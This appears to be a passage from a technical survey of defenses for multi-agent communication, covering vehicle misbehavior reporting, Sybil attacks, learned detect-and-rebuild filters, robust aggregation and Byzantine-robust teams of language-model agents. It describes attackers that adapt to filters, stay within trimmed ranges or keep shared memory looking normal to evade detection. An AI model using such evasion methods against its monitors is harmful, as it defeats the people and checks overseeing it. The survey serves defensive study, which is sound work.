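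Much of the later work replaces fixed thresholds with neural networks that learn patterns over several messages. *FedSecureFormer* (2025) divides the Extension data into sequences of 20 time steps, with nine values per step, and trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to assign each sequence to one of 20 classes. A sequence can reveal a gradual change that no pair of messages would show. However, each sequence starts ten steps after the previous one, so neighboring sequences share half their data. If one neighbor is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the detector can score well by recognizing what it has already seen.

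The learned detectors are hard to rank because they are tested on different attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests its detector on five attacks: a constant position, a constant offset, random positions, random speeds and delayed messages. In all five, a car misreports its own data under one identity, so a high score would be little evidence that the detector can catch attacks that use several identities.

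VeReMi NextGen, the 2026 version, should make comparisons easier. It has 15 types of attack, six of them new, and includes city streets and highways, different driving styles and an attacker share of 20%. Its training and test data come from separate areas of a simulated Ingolstadt, Germany, so a detector cannot succeed by memorizing local roads. Its developers report that its attacks are harder to detect than those in VeReMi Extension, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores on the older data.

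Even a fair comparison of precision and recall doesn't measure how much harm a detector prevents, because missing one message that causes a crash is worse than missing a hundred that change nothing. Wehmer and Baumgart (2021), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection*, argue that per-message scores do not support conclusions about real-world impact and propose measuring the physical effect of an attack instead. VeReMi's recorded logs cannot be used to measure this effect, because no car in them reacts to the detector. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) instead runs attacks in a simulation where cars respond to the messages, and records the resulting commands and traffic.

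### Reporting a sender to an authority

A car can ignore a suspicious message immediately, but only an authority can exclude the sender from the network. ETSI's reporting standard, updated in January 2026, defines the report a car should send to the authority. The report contains the original signed messages, the checks they failed and any supporting evidence, such as sensor readings. The car signs and encrypts the report. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format for American systems.

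The original signatures protect honest cars from false accusations because a hostile reporter cannot forge another car's signed message. Sensor readings are weaker evidence, since the authority has only the reporter's word for them. If a report relies only on radar data, the authority may need similar reports from other cars before it acts.

Reporting is also slow because the car may have to wait for a connection, such as the owner's home Wi-Fi or one at a garage. The standard does not require the car to wait for a decision. A report can help protect other cars later, but it cannot help the receiver decide whether to brake now.

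### One car posing as many

Pseudonyms can let one sender pose as several, which is called a Sybil attack. A car with several certificates valid at the same time can sign messages with different certificates and so appear to be several cars. If five honest cars report free-flowing traffic and one attacker uses six certificates to report a jam, a vote that counts certificates would accept the false report, even though only one of the six cars lied. The corruption budget $C$ therefore has to count all the certificates that attackers can use at once.

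Changing pseudonyms also weakens other checks. The speed check requires an earlier message from the same sender, and the receiver loses that history when the sender switches certificates. An honest car that switches near the receiver looks like a new car that has suddenly appeared, which the sudden-appearance check flags. Switching also lets a dishonest car escape a bad reputation.

An issuer could prevent the attack by giving each car only one valid certificate at a time. But cars could then not choose when to switch certificates, and an observer who saw one expire as another appeared in the same place could easily link the two. Alternatively, an authority could find out which pseudonyms belong to the same car. ETSI requires a report design that prevents the authority receiving the reports from linking a car's short-term and long-term identities. In its example of the wider system, investigators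 may ask other parts of the system to link pseudonyms. Dividing the information makes it harder for any one organization to track drivers, but it cannot help a car that has only seconds to judge whether a reported traffic jam is real.

A receiver can use physical evidence to detect one radio posing as several cars, without identifying anyone. Six cars spread along a road should produce signals of different strengths from different directions, while signals sent under six pseudonyms from one radio will all come from the same place. ETSI lists signal strength and angle of arrival among the measurements a receiver can compare with a claimed position. However, an attacker can vary its transmission power to imitate different distances, so signal strength alone is weak evidence. Public data is of limited help in testing this defense because, according to VeReMi's *Datasets*, only the original of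 the three VeReMi versions records signal strength, and only the two later ones include Sybil attacks.

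## Detecting corrupted messages and rebuilding them

A car that receives an implausible report can discard it and rely on its own sensors. Discarding a message may harm a small team more, because the receiver might need the information an honest message would have contained. A designer also cannot write plausibility rules for learned messages, whose numbers have no units. Xue and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to recognize corrupted messages and another to rebuild them.

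### The two-stage filter

The filter sits between the senders and the step that combines their messages, such as the averaging in CommNet. At each time step, it works as follows:

1. The detector takes each message separately and outputs the probability that it needs rebuilding.
2. The filter makes a random yes-or-no decision for each message, using that probability.
3. The reconstructor takes each flagged message and outputs a replacement in the same format.
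4. The team's usual communication method combines the replacements with the unflagged messages and passes the result to the receivers.

Because the decisions are random, the filter sometimes replaces honest messages. If the detector gives each of eight honest messages a 0.05 probability of being corrupted, the filter will replace at least one of them in about 34% of time steps.

Xue and colleagues train both networks together. Let $m_i$ be the honest message from sender $i$, $\hat m_i$ the message that actually arrived, $h$ the detector and $g$ the reconstructor. In slightly simplified notation, training maximizes

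$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta_1 \log h(y_i \mid \hat m_i) - \beta_2 \lVert m_i - g(\hat m_i)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The part with $A_i$ concerns the team's return. $A_i$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the team did than expected after the detector's decision on message $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the new probability of that decision divided by the old one. If the detector flagged a message with probability 0.4 and the team then did better than expected, training raises that probability. Clipping limits each update. With Xue and colleagues' setting of $\epsilon = 0.5$, raising the probability above 0.6 brings no further gain in that update. This part teaches the detector to concentrate on messages that affect the result, since missing a harmless one doesn't lower the team's return.

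The return alone is a weak training signal when so many messages are possible, so the $\beta_1$ term adds labels. The label $y_i$ indicates whether the attacker altered the message, and the detector scores better the more probability it gives to the correct label. The $\beta_2$ term penalizes the reconstructor for the squared distance between its output and the honest message.

The reconstructor also trains on uncorrupted messages, which it should return unchanged. A false alarm then does little damage, because the replacement is close to the original. Without this training, the reconstructor would treat every input as corrupted and alter messages that were already correct.

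### What the reconstructor can recover

Squared error pushes the reconstructor towards the average of all the honest messages that could lie behind the one it received. How useful this average is depends on what the attacker did. Xue and colleagues consider attackers that add something to the honest message or send a mixture,

$$\hat m = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's own content and $\omega$ its share. At $\omega = 0.5$, half the strength of the honest message remains, and a reconstructor that has learned what $\delta$ usually looks like can subtract it. Their learned attacker also pays a small penalty for moving far from the honest message, which makes recovery easier.

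At $\omega = 1$, nothing of the honest message is left. If $\delta$ also contains no information about the original, the best the reconstructor can do is output the average honest message. In FoodCollector, where positions are random, the average position is near the center of the map, so Blue would head for the obstacle.

Red's false report in the earlier example is difficult for both networks. Because the detector examines each message by itself and (−0.6, 0.5) is a normal position, it cannot tell this report from an honest one. Suppose that nine in ten messages with these coordinates are honest and the tenth comes from an attacker who has changed 0.6 to −0.6. The reconstructor's best output for the first coordinate is then $0.9 \times (-0.6) + 0.1 \times 0.6 = -0.48$. This shifts the honest reports by 0.12 and barely corrects the false one.

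### Results against an attacker that does not adapt

Xue and colleagues first trained each team without attacks. They then picked one agent at random, trained it to send harmful messages, froze its network and trained the filter against it. The corrupted agent chose its actions as before and attacked only through its messages.

In Predator Prey, the CommNet team's return hardly fell while the attacker was untrained and its messages were effectively random noise. Once trained, the attacker cut the team's return by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when each carried a penalty of 0.5 points. The filter restored the return to nearly its original level in both versions.

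For TarMAC, they used two versions of Traffic Junction. The easy map has one junction and at most five cars, while the hard one has four junctions and up to 20 cars. The table gives the success rates with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs:

| Map | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

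On the easy map, the filter recovered about 73% of the loss, and the intervals with and without the filter do not overlap. The averages on the hard map suggest a similar recovery, but the intervals are too wide to support it. The attacked team's interval runs from about 81% to 96%, which includes the success rate without any attack. The hard map results are therefore weak evidence that the attack worked, and even weaker evidence that the filter stopped it.

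The third set of tests used StarCraft battles with agents trained by NDQ, a method that teaches agents to send as little as possible. The filter restored the win rate to around 60% on one map and 55% on another. On the second map, only one of the team's three units, the Overseer, can find the enemy. The enemy's position is therefore exclusive information, and the filter could not restore it if an attacker completely replaced the Overseer's messages.

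Xue and colleagues also disabled each stage in turn. When they replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, the team hardly recovered. When they removed the detector and rebuilt the message of a randomly chosen agent, the defense also performed poorly. These results show that the filter must find the corrupted message and not replace it with nonsense. They leave open whether rebuilding a message is better than deleting it, because random content may do more harm than an empty message. They also leave open whether the detector is necessary, since the filter could instead pass every message through the reconstructor, which has learned to leave uncorrupted ones unchanged.

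### When the attacker retrains

The filter nearly removed the effect of the first attacker but did much worse once the attacker could adapt to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the trained filter for CommNet and trained the attacker again, the team's return fell by about 30% in the version of Predator Prey without a penalty for failed catches and by about 20% in the version with one. NDQ's win rate also dropped significantly.

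Their answer is R-MACRL, which treats attack and defense as a zero-sum game, a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender wants the filter with the highest return against the worst attack:

$$\max_{\text{filter}}\ \min_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The algorithm builds a population of filters and a population of attackers. In each round, it tests every filter against every attacker and records the average returns in a table. It uses the table to compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain by switching alone. It then trains a new attacker against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers, and adds both to the populations.

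A small invented table shows why a mixture can help:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 | 28 |
| Filter B | 30 | 38 |

Always using filter A guarantees the team a return of only 28, and always using filter B guarantees 30. If the team picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, its expected return is 34 against either attack. This benefit depends on the attacker not knowing which filter the team has picked. An attack outside the table could push the expected return below 34, so the algorithm keeps training new attackers.

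Xue and colleagues compared this mixture with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the team's expected return, for which higher (or less negative) is better:

| Method | Task | Single filter | R-MACRL | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Predator Prey, no penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 | 2.5% |
| CommNet | Predator Prey, penalty of 0.5 | 31.91 | 35.38 | 10.9% |
| TarMAC | Traffic Junction, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 | 3.8% |
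| TarMAC | Traffic Junction, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 | 4.8% |
| NDQ | StarCraft, Hydralisk map | 11.32 | 12.36 | 9.2% |
| NDQ | StarCraft, Overseer map | 16.33 | 17.70 | 8.4% |

R-MACRL did better in all six cases, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the gains are modest. How much of the original damage the defense repairs is also hard to tell. The researchers stopped training their first CommNet attacker once it had cut the return by 40%, to 23, which implies a return of about 38 without an attack. But in the table, the defended team scores 41.75 under attack. The two sets of numbers are evidently on different scales, so the utilities cannot be expressed as a share of performance without an attack.

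The comparison also doesn't include a new attacker trained against the finished defense, the test that exposed the single filter's weakness. A mixture that does well against the attackers in its own population might still have a weakness that none of them found. Training finds only approximate best responses, so R-MACRL doesn't provide a certificate of robustness.

Xue and colleagues also tested the single filter against two attackers in a team of four. It still restored coordination, but needed much longer training. A majority vote would fail here because half of the senders were corrupted, whereas the filter detects the style of the attackers' messages and doesn't depend on how many senders agree. This advantage lasts only as long as corrupted messages look different from honest ones. The researchers also assumed that the attackers do not coordinate.

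### A test by other researchers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, added R-MACRL to two newer communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn whom to contact. They attacked the teams with messages that a reinforcement-learning attacker had optimized to minimize the reward. The win rates for T2MAC were:

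| Task | No attack, no filter | No attack, R-MACRL | Attack, no filter | Attack, R-MACRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 81.2% | 80.9% | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 87.4% | 84.9% | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Predator Prey | 88.6% | 88.0% | 37.9% | 38.2% |

In StarCraft, the attack lowered the team's performance by 53.4 percentage points, and R-MACRL recovered 5.4 of those points, about 10%. It recovered the largest share, about 17%, in Cooperative Navigation, where agents must reach landmarks without colliding, and less than 1% in Predator Prey. For I2C, the share recovered was between 5% and 13%. These shares are far below the 73% that Xue and colleagues' filter recovered on the easy Traffic Junction map against an attacker that did not adapt.

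When nobody attacked, the filter had little effect on the win rate, changing it by between −2.5 and +1.0 points across the eight combinations of method and task. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower win rate in StarCraft to the filter altering correct messages, the same kind of error as the shift to −0.48 in the example above.

Ma and colleagues were promoting a competing defense, so they had less reason to tune R-MACRL carefully, and their tables give no confidence intervals. Still, their results are consistent with the drop Xue and colleagues themselves found when they retrained the attacker. A designer should not expect this kind of filter to restore most of a team's performance against an attacker that can adapt.

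### Labels and trust in the filter

Training the filter requires a label for each message and the unaltered version of every altered one, which are easy to get in a simulator and hard to get elsewhere. Both come from attacks that the designer generates, so the filter may not recognize other kinds of attack. Yu and colleagues also train their defense on altered messages, but they label each message by whether it favors the best action, so an altered message can count as harmless and an unaltered one as harmful.

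The team must also be able to trust the filter itself. If a single shared program filters everyone's messages, an intruder who takes it over can rewrite all of them, and the corruption budget $C$ offers no protection. Giving each receiver its own copy avoids this, but an intruder who captures one agent then has the filter's weights and can test messages against them in private. Xue and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the networks it attacks, because they consider full knowledge unrealistic. This assumption seems too favorable to the defender when a captured agent carries a copy of the filter.

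### Detecting unusual behavior without examples of attacks

A detector can avoid the need for labels by learning only what normal behavior looks like. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. The predictor is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. It outputs a probability $p_l(a)$ for each action $a$ that the teammate could take at step $l$. The agent then averages a score over the last $w$ steps,

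$$c_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)},$$

where $a_l$ is the action the teammate actually took, and raises an alarm if $c_t$ falls below a threshold. A step contributes 0 if the teammate takes the likeliest action. If the likeliest action has a probability of 0.6 and the teammate takes one with a probability of 0.06, the step contributes $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. Dividing by the highest probability prevents false alarms in situations where many actions are reasonable and each one has a low probability.

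Kazari and colleagues measured detection performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more abnormal than a normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was between 0.979 and 1 in four tasks for attacks that changed the victim's actions directly, and between 0.873 and 0.999 for attacks on the victim's observations. Each agent needs a predictor for every teammate, so a team of nine needs 72 predictors.

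They also considered an attacker that knows the predictors and thresholds and tries to minimize the team's return while keeping its average score above every observer's threshold. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so they replaced it with a simpler one and proved that its exact solution does at least as much damage as any attack that meets the original condition. That exact solution would give the defender an upper limit on the harm from an undetected attacker, but reinforcement learning finds only an approximate one, which may understate the worst case. Because the condition applies only to the average score, an attack that meets it could still set off an alarm in a single run.

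This detector would miss the attackers that Xue and colleagues studied, because those agents acted normally and lied only in their messages. If a false message from Red sends Blue the wrong way, the other agents might flag Blue, whose behavior has changed, instead of Red. The method is more useful for detecting a captured robot that also moves strangely. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the method to continuous actions, such as acceleration, by predicting a bell-shaped distribution instead of a list of probabilities.

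### Rebuilding from earlier observations

If an attacker has replaced a message completely, the receiver needs another source from which to rebuild it. One source is what the team knew a moment before. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, improved a method called MARO, in which each agent predicts how its teammates' observations will change. If $o_{t-1}$ is the team's joint observation at the previous step, the agent estimates the current one as

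$$\hat o_t = o_{t-1} + \widehat{\Delta o}_{t-1},$$

and uses the relevant part to fill in any message that did not arrive. The original predictor treats all training data alike. Kafadar and colleagues instead weight each step in proportion to $\max(0,\,1+\lambda \hat A_t)$, where $\hat A_t$ is the advantage of the actions the team took. With their setting of $\lambda = 1$, a step with an advantage of 0.5 counts three times as much as one with −0.5, and a step with −1 or less counts for nothing. The predictor thus concentrates on the behavior that the team is learning to repeat.

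In a task called HearSee, one agent observes the target but not its own position, and the other observes both agents' positions but not the target. With every message delivered, the team's return was about −24. When only 20% arrived, the return was −35.9 with the original predictor and −26.3 with the weighted one. When none arrived, it was −102.6 with the original and −37.5 with the weighted one. The weighting also helped in two navigation tasks but not in two others, where losing messages had hardly hurt the original method.

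These experiments tested random message loss, not attacks. An agent knows when a message is missing, but it has to detect a false one before it can replace it. It also predicts from earlier messages, so accepting a false report will distort its later estimates. Ignoring steps with poor results could also become a weakness, because an attack tends to put the team in situations where results are poor. No predictor can supply information that only the sender has, such as the position of blue food that Red has just found.

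Two more methods deal with incomplete messages rather than hostile ones. *M2I2* (2025) aims to make communication efficient by training a decoder to rebuild the state of the world from the partial information in agents' messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses a model of the channel to distinguish lossy messages from intact ones and separates their effects on the agents' decisions during training.

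### Messages that are easier to repair

The sender can also make recovery easier by including redundant information. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), a speaker and a listener developed their own code for identifying objects while the channel randomly hid parts of each message. The speaker learned to repeat information, so the listener could often choose the right object from what remained. When pairs trained on a perfect channel, the first symbol appeared to carry more of the meaning than the others, and hiding it did more harm.

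Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, changed the message format for a similar purpose. They criticize filters such as R-MACRL for adding stages that make training and deployment need more resources. Their method, Herm, assigns a long random vector to each object and attribute and combines these into one message. Red's report would link the vector for "blue food" to those for its two coordinates. The receiver reverses the operations to obtain a rough vector for each coordinate, then picks the most similar entry in a dictionary of known values.

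This tolerates noise because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 256 typically has a magnitude of only about 0.06, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A moderately distorted vector is therefore still closer to the right entry than to unrelated ones. Neighboring values of the same coordinate have similar vectors by design, so noise is more likely to cause a small error than a large one. Song and colleagues report that Herm outperformed other methods under various kinds of noise. However, if Red is corrupted and encodes −0.6 correctly, Blue will decode −0.6 whether or not that value is true.

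A defense for teams of language-model agents can request a new message instead of repairing the corrupted one. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates the effect of an incoming message on the team and uses a reconstruction model to score how abnormal the result is. If the score is too high, it deletes the message and has the agent generate another. This works only if the sender is honest and the message was corrupted in transit.

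## Combining messages with medians, trimmed means and agreement scores

A receiver with several reports about the same quantity can limit the harm from a false one, without identifying it, by combining them in a way that prevents a minority of senders from moving the result very far. Such methods require no keys or examples of attacks, but honest senders must outnumber corrupted ones and report on the same thing.

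### Means, medians and trimmed means

Suppose eight teammates tell a robot how many meters away a door is. Six honestly report 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and two falsely report 100.

- The mean is the sum divided by the number of reports, here 230.3/8, or 28.8.
- The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of reports is even. Here the middle values are 5.1 and 5.2, so the median is 5.15.
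- The two-sided trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest reports and averages the rest. With $k=2$, it drops 4.8, 4.9 and both reports of 100, and the other four average 5.15.

The honest reports alone have a mean and a median of 5.05, so the attacker has moved the result by 10 centimeters. Two very low reports would have moved it to 4.95 instead. No pair of false reports can push the median or this trimmed mean outside the range from 4.95 to 5.15.

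The trimmed mean depends on a good estimate of the corruption budget $C$. With $k=1$, one false report with a value of 100 survives trimming and the result is 20.9. The median has no such setting and tolerates up to three false reports out of eight. However, the trimmed mean can average more of the honest reports, which usually reduces ordinary sensor noise.

The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of its inputs that an attacker must replace to move the result as far as it likes. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, write it as

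$$\epsilon^* = \min_{1\le m\le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X}\lVert t(X)-t(\tilde X)\rVert = \infty\Big\},$$

where $t$ is the method, $X$ holds the $n$ original inputs, and $\tilde X$ is any version with $m$ of them replaced. For eight reports, the breakdown point is 1/8 for the mean, 3/8 for the trimmed mean with $k=2$, and 1/2 for the median. Davies and Gather trace this version of the definition to work by Donoho in 1982 and by Donoho and Huber in 1983.

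A breakdown point doesn't indicate how large the error can be when the fraction of corrupted messages is below it. It is also of little use when message values are bounded, as in FoodCollector, because corrupted messages then can't move even the mean infinitely far.

### Why the median stays within the honest range

If fewer than half of the reports are false, the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest report. At least half of the reports are always at or above the median. If the median were above every honest report, all of those reports would be false, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a median below every honest report.

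The trimmed mean has the same guarantee if $k \ge C$. When a false report survives the trimming, the receiver has dropped at least $C$ reports that are as high or higher. At most $C-1$ of these can be false, so at least one is honest, and the surviving report cannot exceed it. By the same argument, the surviving report cannot be lower than every honest report.

The guarantee weakens as the honest senders' reports move further apart. If three honest agents report 0 and three report 10, two corrupted senders can make the median either 0 or 10.

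### Attacks that stay within the range

An attacker who knows about the trimming can send values that survive it and systematically bias the result. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection to trimmed means of the network parameters that agents exchange during training. It proposes instead that each agent also relay what its neighbors sent, so a receiver can compare copies that arrived by different paths. This helps against tampering on individual links, but not against a corrupted sender that broadcasts the same false value to everyone.

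The harm can grow well before half of the senders are corrupted. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested ten agents that each reported a probability, some of them attackers that reported low values to hide positive cases. As the number of attackers rose, the share of positives that the trimmed mean missed climbed from 13% to 31%, then jumped to 84.5% when five of the ten agents were attackers. The paper attributes part of the weakness to the fact that medians and trimmed means don't take a sender's past errors into account. A method that weighted agents by their past usefulness missed fewer positives, but it still missed 64.6% with five attackers.

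*Degeneracy-Aware Resilient Resource Allocation in Cell-Free Cache-Aided MU-MIMO Networks* (2026) combines trimming with memory for messages between nodes in a wireless network. The receiver first drops the extremes, then averages the remaining values $x_i$ with trust weights $\tau_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i x_i}{\sum_i \tau_i}.$$

Trimming removes large errors whatever the sender's record, while falling trust reduces the influence of a sender that is slightly wrong again and again.

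Trust in individual senders is less useful if the attacker can corrupt different senders at every step. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (2025) presents a method for this case, in which each node repeatedly asks three random nodes for their values and adopts the median. If 10% of the messages contain an extremely high value, the median is extremely high with a probability of 2.8%, because at least two of the three messages must contain such a value. At the end, each node samples several more values and outputs their median, because new corruption can enter in every round.

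### Medians of learned vectors

Most messages contain several numbers. The simplest extension is to apply the median or trimmed mean to each coordinate separately, which is how *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) defines the trimmed mean for vectors. *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) uses this method on messages containing agents' estimates of each other's decisions.

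The coordinate-wise median of learned messages can be meaningless even when every sender is honest. Suppose three agents send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which the team has learned to use for "north", "east" and "west". Each coordinate has two 0s and one 1, so the median is (0, 0, 0). No agent sent this vector, and it may never have appeared in the receiver's training.

The guarantee still holds for each coordinate, but together the coordinates only confine the result to a box. The convex hull of a set of vectors, which contains all their weighted averages, is usually smaller than this box. In the example, the entries of every vector in the hull add up to 1, so (0, 0, 0) lies outside it. *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* (Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for robots that agree on a meeting place. If the robots trim each coordinate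 separately, they may meet outside the area between their starting positions, where it might not be safe.

Abbas and colleagues use a centerpoint, a point for which every half-space containing it also contains at least $N/(d+1)$ of the $N$ vectors, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The receiver can be sure of finding a point inside the honest hull only if $N > (d+1)C$. For positions on a map, $d=2$, so four vectors are enough to tolerate one false vector. For FoodCollector's eight-number messages, the receiver would need ten vectors, but Blue has only nine, even counting its own. For a learned message of 64 numbers, the receiver would need 66.

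Removing outliers before averaging does not avoid this limit in general. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various methods of this kind have breakdown points no higher than $1/(d+1)$.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages:

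$$y^* = \arg\min_y \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y\rVert.$$

For the three vectors above, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which lies inside the hull, although no agent sent it either. It is robust because each message pulls on the result with the same strength, so a false message 10 kilometers away pulls no harder than one 10 meters away.

Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, turns this into a bound. Suppose that all the honest messages lie within a distance $r$ of some point $z$, and that a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of all messages is false. Let $D$ be the distance from $z$ to the geometric median, with $D > r$. Each honest message then pulls towards $z$ with a strength of at least $\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2}$, and each false one pulls away with a strength of at most 1. The pulls cancel out at the geometric median, so

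$$(1-\alpha)\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2} \le \alpha, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D \le \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\,r.$$

With two false messages out of eight, the result is within $1.06r$ of $z$, and with three it is within $1.25r$. The bound does not depend on message length, which makes it useful for long learned vectors, but it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half.

The geometric median always lies in the hull of all the messages, but not necessarily in the hull of the honest ones. Staying inside the honest hull isn't always better, though. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that a method guaranteed to pick a point in the honest hull can land arbitrarily far from the honest messages' geometric median. For short vectors, the coordinate-wise median may be good enough. When Minsker compared error bounds for estimating an average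 from noisy data at 90% confidence, the geometric median's bound was better than the coordinate-wise median's only for vectors with at least 165 entries.

If the receiver needs a message that somebody actually sent, it can use the medoid, the message with the smallest total distance to the others. The guarantee is weaker: if three quarters of the messages are within $r$ of $z$, the medoid is within $4r$ of $z$, by the bound in *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013).

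### Robust aggregation in graph networks

A graph neural network treats agents as nodes and communication links as edges. In each layer, a node combines its neighbors' vectors, usually with a sum or a mean, and uses the result to update its own. Geisler and colleagues replaced this step with the Soft Medoid, a weighted average that gives central vectors more weight:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j \lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q \exp\!\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j \lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\big)}, \qquad t(X)=\sum_i s_i x_i.$$

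As the temperature $T$ rises from very low to very high, the result shifts from the medoid to the mean. Unlike the exact medoid, the result changes smoothly with its inputs, so gradients can pass through it to train the rest of the network.

Geisler and colleagues prove that, for any finite temperature, the breakdown point approaches 1/2 as the number of inputs grows. This guarantees a finite error but not a small one, and they don't derive how large it can be. For the eight reports about the door, a temperature of 1 gives 5.10, because the two reports of 100 get almost no weight. A temperature of 1,000 gives about 22.7, although the breakdown point is the same. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves the same breakdown point for a related method, the Soft Median.

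The experiments tested attacks that add false links to citation networks, not attacks on messages between agents. The Soft Medoid made the network about three times as robust on one dataset and 5.5 times as robust on another. Robustness increased by a factor of eight for nodes with few links, which are the closest match to agents in a small team.

If the network already gives its neighbors different weights, the guarantee holds only if the corrupted neighbors have less than half of the total weight. With learned attention, a single attacker can exceed this limit, as in the earlier example where one corrupted message got a weight of 0.95.

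### Ranking messages written in words

Trimming requires values that can be sorted, so agents that exchange text must first score it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the answers that language-model agents send each other. In each round, an agent rates its neighbors' answers and its own between 0 and 1. It discards up to $C$ of the lowest-rated answers that score below its own, then writes a new answer based on the rest.

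The agents must have enough links for good answers to spread after this filtering. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $C+1$ or more neighbors outside that group. Under this condition, every agent keeps at least one neighbor, and the filtering cannot split the network into isolated parts.

One experiment tested seven agents on commonsense questions, with four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker that claimed to be fully confident. When every agent was linked to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% with an earlier method that relied on the senders' own confidence ratings, but stayed at 69.5% with the new method. The guarantee covers only the receiver's ratings, so a receiver that rates a wrong answer as more convincing than a correct one will keep the wrong answer.

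*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has separate evaluator agents rate the answers and combines their ratings with the geometric median. This works as long as most of the evaluators are honest. Lee and colleagues object that the method is fragile when ratings vary widely and that every evaluator must be linked to every agent that writes answers.

### When honest messages should differ

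Robust averages became popular for combining gradients, the proposed changes to a network's weights that several computers calculate during training. Those computers usually estimate roughly the same thing, so a gradient far from the others is suspicious. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, point out that messages between working agents are different, because an honest agent may be the outlier when it has information the others lack.

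If only Red has found the blue food and the other seven messages contain zeros, the coordinate-wise median is zero and Blue never learns where the food is. Mitchell and colleagues observed this problem when they replaced the sum with a median in a graph network for robots exploring an area. The median also filtered out most of the honest messages.

An outlying message can also do harm without being large. Brito and Baquero studied language-model agents that share their internal memory, and tested a filter that rejects memory of unusual magnitude. The filter stopped crude attacks, but an attacker that kept the magnitude normal went undetected and reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 32.3% to 7.7%.

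### Confidence weights from a Gaussian process

Mitchell and colleagues' filter takes into account how much honest messages ought to agree. Two drones over neighboring parts of a picture should send related messages, while drones over opposite corners may send very different ones. The receiver needs to know the senders' relative positions and compares their messages as follows:

1. Each agent encodes its observation with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses the observation into a short vector $z$ while the other rebuilds the observation from it. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $z$, and these numbers are the message.
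2. The receiver uses a Gaussian process to work out how the encodings should be related. A Gaussian process assigns a joint bell-shaped distribution to the values at any set of positions. Its kernel, here a neural network trained with the encoder, gives the covariance of two agents' encodings from their relative position.
3. The receiver considers three explanations for each message. If it is true, it should fit the other true messages. If it is a plausible lie, it describes a realistic observation that is unrelated to the sender's surroundings. If it is an implausible lie, it could be anything.
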